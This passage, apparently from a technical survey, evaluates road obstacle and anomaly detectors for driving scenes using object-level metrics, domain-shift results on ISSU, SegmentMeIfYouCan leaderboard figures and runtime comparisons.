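$$\text{sIoU}(k) = \frac{|k \cap \hat K(k)|}{|(k \cup \hat K(k)) \setminus A(k)|}.$$

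Removing $A(k)$ avoids a penalty when one prediction correctly covers two neighbouring objects. An object counts as found if its sIoU exceeds a cut-off $\tau$. A predicted component counts as false if the anomalous share of its pixels is at most $\tau$. With TP objects found, FN missed and FP false components, the object-level score is

$$F_1(\tau) = \frac{2\,\text{TP}}{2\,\text{TP} + \text{FN} + \text{FP}},$$

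and Chan and colleagues average it over cut-offs from 0.25 to 0.75.

This measure penalizes detectors with coarse feature maps. A 0.3-metre obstacle at 50 metres covers about 185 pixels. If a detector flags a block of 32 by 32 pixels around it, the overlap is 185/1,024, or 18%. Even at the lowest cut-off, the obstacle counts as missed and the block as a false alarm. Yet a car that brakes for the block has reacted correctly, so it is useful to also report the share of objects with at least one flagged pixel.

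The benchmark's clean-up step also affects the results, because by default it deletes predicted components smaller than 50 pixels in the obstacle track and 500 pixels in the anomaly track. Chan and colleagues say they based these limits on the smallest true components, but they also give the smallest sizes as 18 and 122 pixels, so the step can delete a correct detection. The step has a large effect on density scores such as the Mahalanobis distance, whose false components on RoadObstacle21 fall from 13,630 to 1,104 at a cut-off of 0.5.

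Published papers cover only parts of this test. Chan and colleagues report the most detailed breakdown, with separate results by object size, object type and road surface. They divided the obstacles of RoadObstacle21 into eight size groups and found that detectors often failed to flag a single pixel of the smallest ones. DenseHybrid's evaluation includes results by distance, though with a separate FPR95 for each range. Delić and colleagues report pixel measures and object-level AP for SAFe, but no breakdown by size, depth or boundary distance. Lee and colleagues and Blum and colleagues report only pixel measures. None of these papers reports false-alarm rates by distance from a class boundary, which would show how much blended features matter.

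Varghese and colleagues show why those rates should appear next to recall. Their road masks end a few pixels short of kerbs and guardrails, which leaves thin false alarms along the edge. They widen the mask by 10 pixels to remove these, but acknowledge that this can also make the detector miss small obstacles near the edge. If only false alarms were counted, wider masks would look better even when they caused more missed obstacles.

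### Unfamiliar surroundings

Blum and colleagues concluded from the large differences between their test sets that methods based on feature vectors are sensitive to visual appearance. The 2019 flow's false alarms on the varied road surfaces of RoadObstacle21 fit this conclusion. In the object counts of Chan and colleagues, at a cut-off of 0.25, the flow found 62% of the objects in Lost and Found without known classes and 63% of those in RoadObstacle21, but it produced about 2 false components per image on the first set and 34 on the second. RoadObstacle21 has about two and a half times as much scored road per image, which explains only a small part of the increase.

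Different surfaces also make it hard to use one threshold. The AP of the Mahalanobis distance is 85% on grey asphalt, 84% on brick, 66% on gravel and 61% on a motorway. It is 47% on dark asphalt after rain, 26% on a cracked road with snow beside it, and 14% where the sun reflects off a wet road. The average of these seven values is 55%, but AP over all the images together is 21%.

For example, suppose that on asphalt the road scores 1 and an obstacle scores 5, while on wet road the road scores 10 and an obstacle scores 15. The ranking is perfect within each group, but when the groups are combined, the obstacle on asphalt ranks below every pixel of wet road. A threshold adapted to the surface would help if the car could recognise the surface reliably.

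ISSU allows a more direct test. The table adds to the static obstacle results given earlier and shows how results change when the model is trained on Cityscapes instead of Indian roads. Obstacle results cover only the road, while anomaly results cover the whole scene. All figures are percentages.

| Detector | Obstacle AP, temporal | Obstacle FPR95, temporal | Anomaly AP, static | Anomaly FPR95, static |
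|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFe | 87.4 → 85.8 | 4.4 → 4.8 | 58.8 → 32.1 | 17.7 → 16.9 |
| PixOOD | 83.1 → 84.3 | 10.1 → 10.8 | 20.3 → 11.4 | 39.4 → 73.7 |
| RbA | 57.2 → 37.9 | 33.7 → 87.9 | 79.1 → 56.4 | 3.9 → 80.7 |

SAFe's obstacle results barely change, but its anomaly AP falls by almost half. Most of the new false alarms must therefore come from off the road, where Indian buildings, shopfronts and vehicles differ from German ones. Broadly trained, frozen features seem to be enough to keep the obstacle results stable. SAFe also uses SAM 3 to remove road surfaces by name, but PixOOD is just as stable on the road without that step.

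SAFe's anomaly FPR95 stays near 17% while its AP drops sharply. Some Indian scenery now scores higher than many real anomalies, but the share of normal pixels scoring above the hardest anomalies hasn't grown. RbA, which trains with outlier exposure, keeps a higher AP than SAFe after training on Cityscapes, but it has to flag 81% of the normal pixels to catch 95% of the anomalous ones.

Even these comparisons don't test whether a threshold set on one dataset works on another. FPR95 uses the test set's labels to find its threshold, so the threshold moves with the scores. If all scores on Indian roads rose by 100, AP and FPR95 wouldn't change, but a threshold fixed on Cityscapes might flag the whole image. A direct test would set the threshold on normal Cityscapes images and report recall and false alarms in India at that threshold. Delić and colleagues don't report this for ISSU.

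### Current results

The two tracks of SegmentMeIfYouCan are still the most useful common comparison because their test labels are hidden. The next table uses the results that Delić and colleagues listed in September 2026. The precision columns come from the formula above, using the benchmark's pixel shares of 0.3% for obstacles and 14% for anomalies. All figures are percentages.

| Detector | Training data | Obstacle AP | FPR95 | Precision at 95% recall | Anomaly AP | FPR95 | Precision at 95% recall |
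|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFe | Cityscapes | 95.5 | 0.04 | 88 | 95.9 | 4.1 | 80 |
| FlowCLAS | Cityscapes with pasted COCO objects | 94.2 | 0.1 | 74 | 94.3 | 6.6 | 71 |
| UNO | Road scenes with stand-in anomalies | 93.2 | 0.2 | 59 | 96.3 | 2.0 | 89 |
| PixOOD | Cityscapes | 88.9 | 0.3 | 49 | 68.9 | 54.3 | 23 |

SAFe leads on obstacles and UNO leads on anomalies. The precision values for obstacles are approximate, because an FPR95 reported as 0.1% could be anywhere from 0.05% to 0.15%, which puts precision between 85% and 66%. These values still separate the detectors more clearly than AP does.

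Small differences in AP aren't reliable. Delić and colleagues list an obstacle AP of 95.1% for RbA, but Lee and colleagues list 91.8%, presumably for a different version. That gap is larger than the one between SAFe and UNO. Results on the public validation images, such as those of Yan and Elger, aren't comparable with test-set results. Even plain softmax confidence has an obstacle AP of 43.4% on the validation images, compared with 15.7% on the test set.

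The newest work, from October and November 2026, concerns 3D scenes measured by laser, so its numbers aren't comparable with those above. *DriveOSS* covers 52 driving scenes, including night, rain and snow, and reports that unseen objects remain a major challenge. *ReinSeg* (Zhang, Wang and Zuo, 2026) adds camera information to an existing laser-based detector. On the validation scans of the STU benchmark, this raises AP from 27.5% to 35.7% and lowers FPR95 from 34.9% to 10.6%. To reach 95% recall, the detector now has to flag 20.6 million points instead of 67.5 million. The improvement is large, but the detector still raises far more false alarms than the best camera-based detectors do on road obstacles.

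### Running time

Adding Gaussians to a segmenter barely changes its running time. Mukhoti and colleagues measured 0.26 seconds per image for their density method and 0.28 seconds for softmax alone, a difference too small to mean much. Random dropout took 1.58 seconds, and three separately trained networks took 0.88. These timings are for Pascal VOC photographs, which are much smaller than Cityscapes frames, on a Quadro RTX 6000 graphics card.

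Chan and colleagues measured very different times on an older graphics card with larger images: 1.2 seconds for softmax confidence, 10.7 for the 2019 flow and 63.6 for the Mahalanobis distance. With 256 features, 19 classes and 8,192 locations, the Mahalanobis distances take about 10 billion multiplications, which a modern card can do in a small fraction of a second, so the implementation probably computed far more than the basic score requires.

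Mukhoti and colleagues put the limit for real-time use at about 0.2 seconds per image. SAFe takes 7.7 seconds, 75% of which goes to the mask step. At 50 kilometres per hour, a car travels less than 4 metres in 0.26 seconds, about 27 metres in the 1.9 seconds that SAFe takes without masks, and 107 metres in the full 7.7 seconds. If an obstacle was 100 metres away when the camera took the picture, the car would hit it before SAFe finished processing the image.
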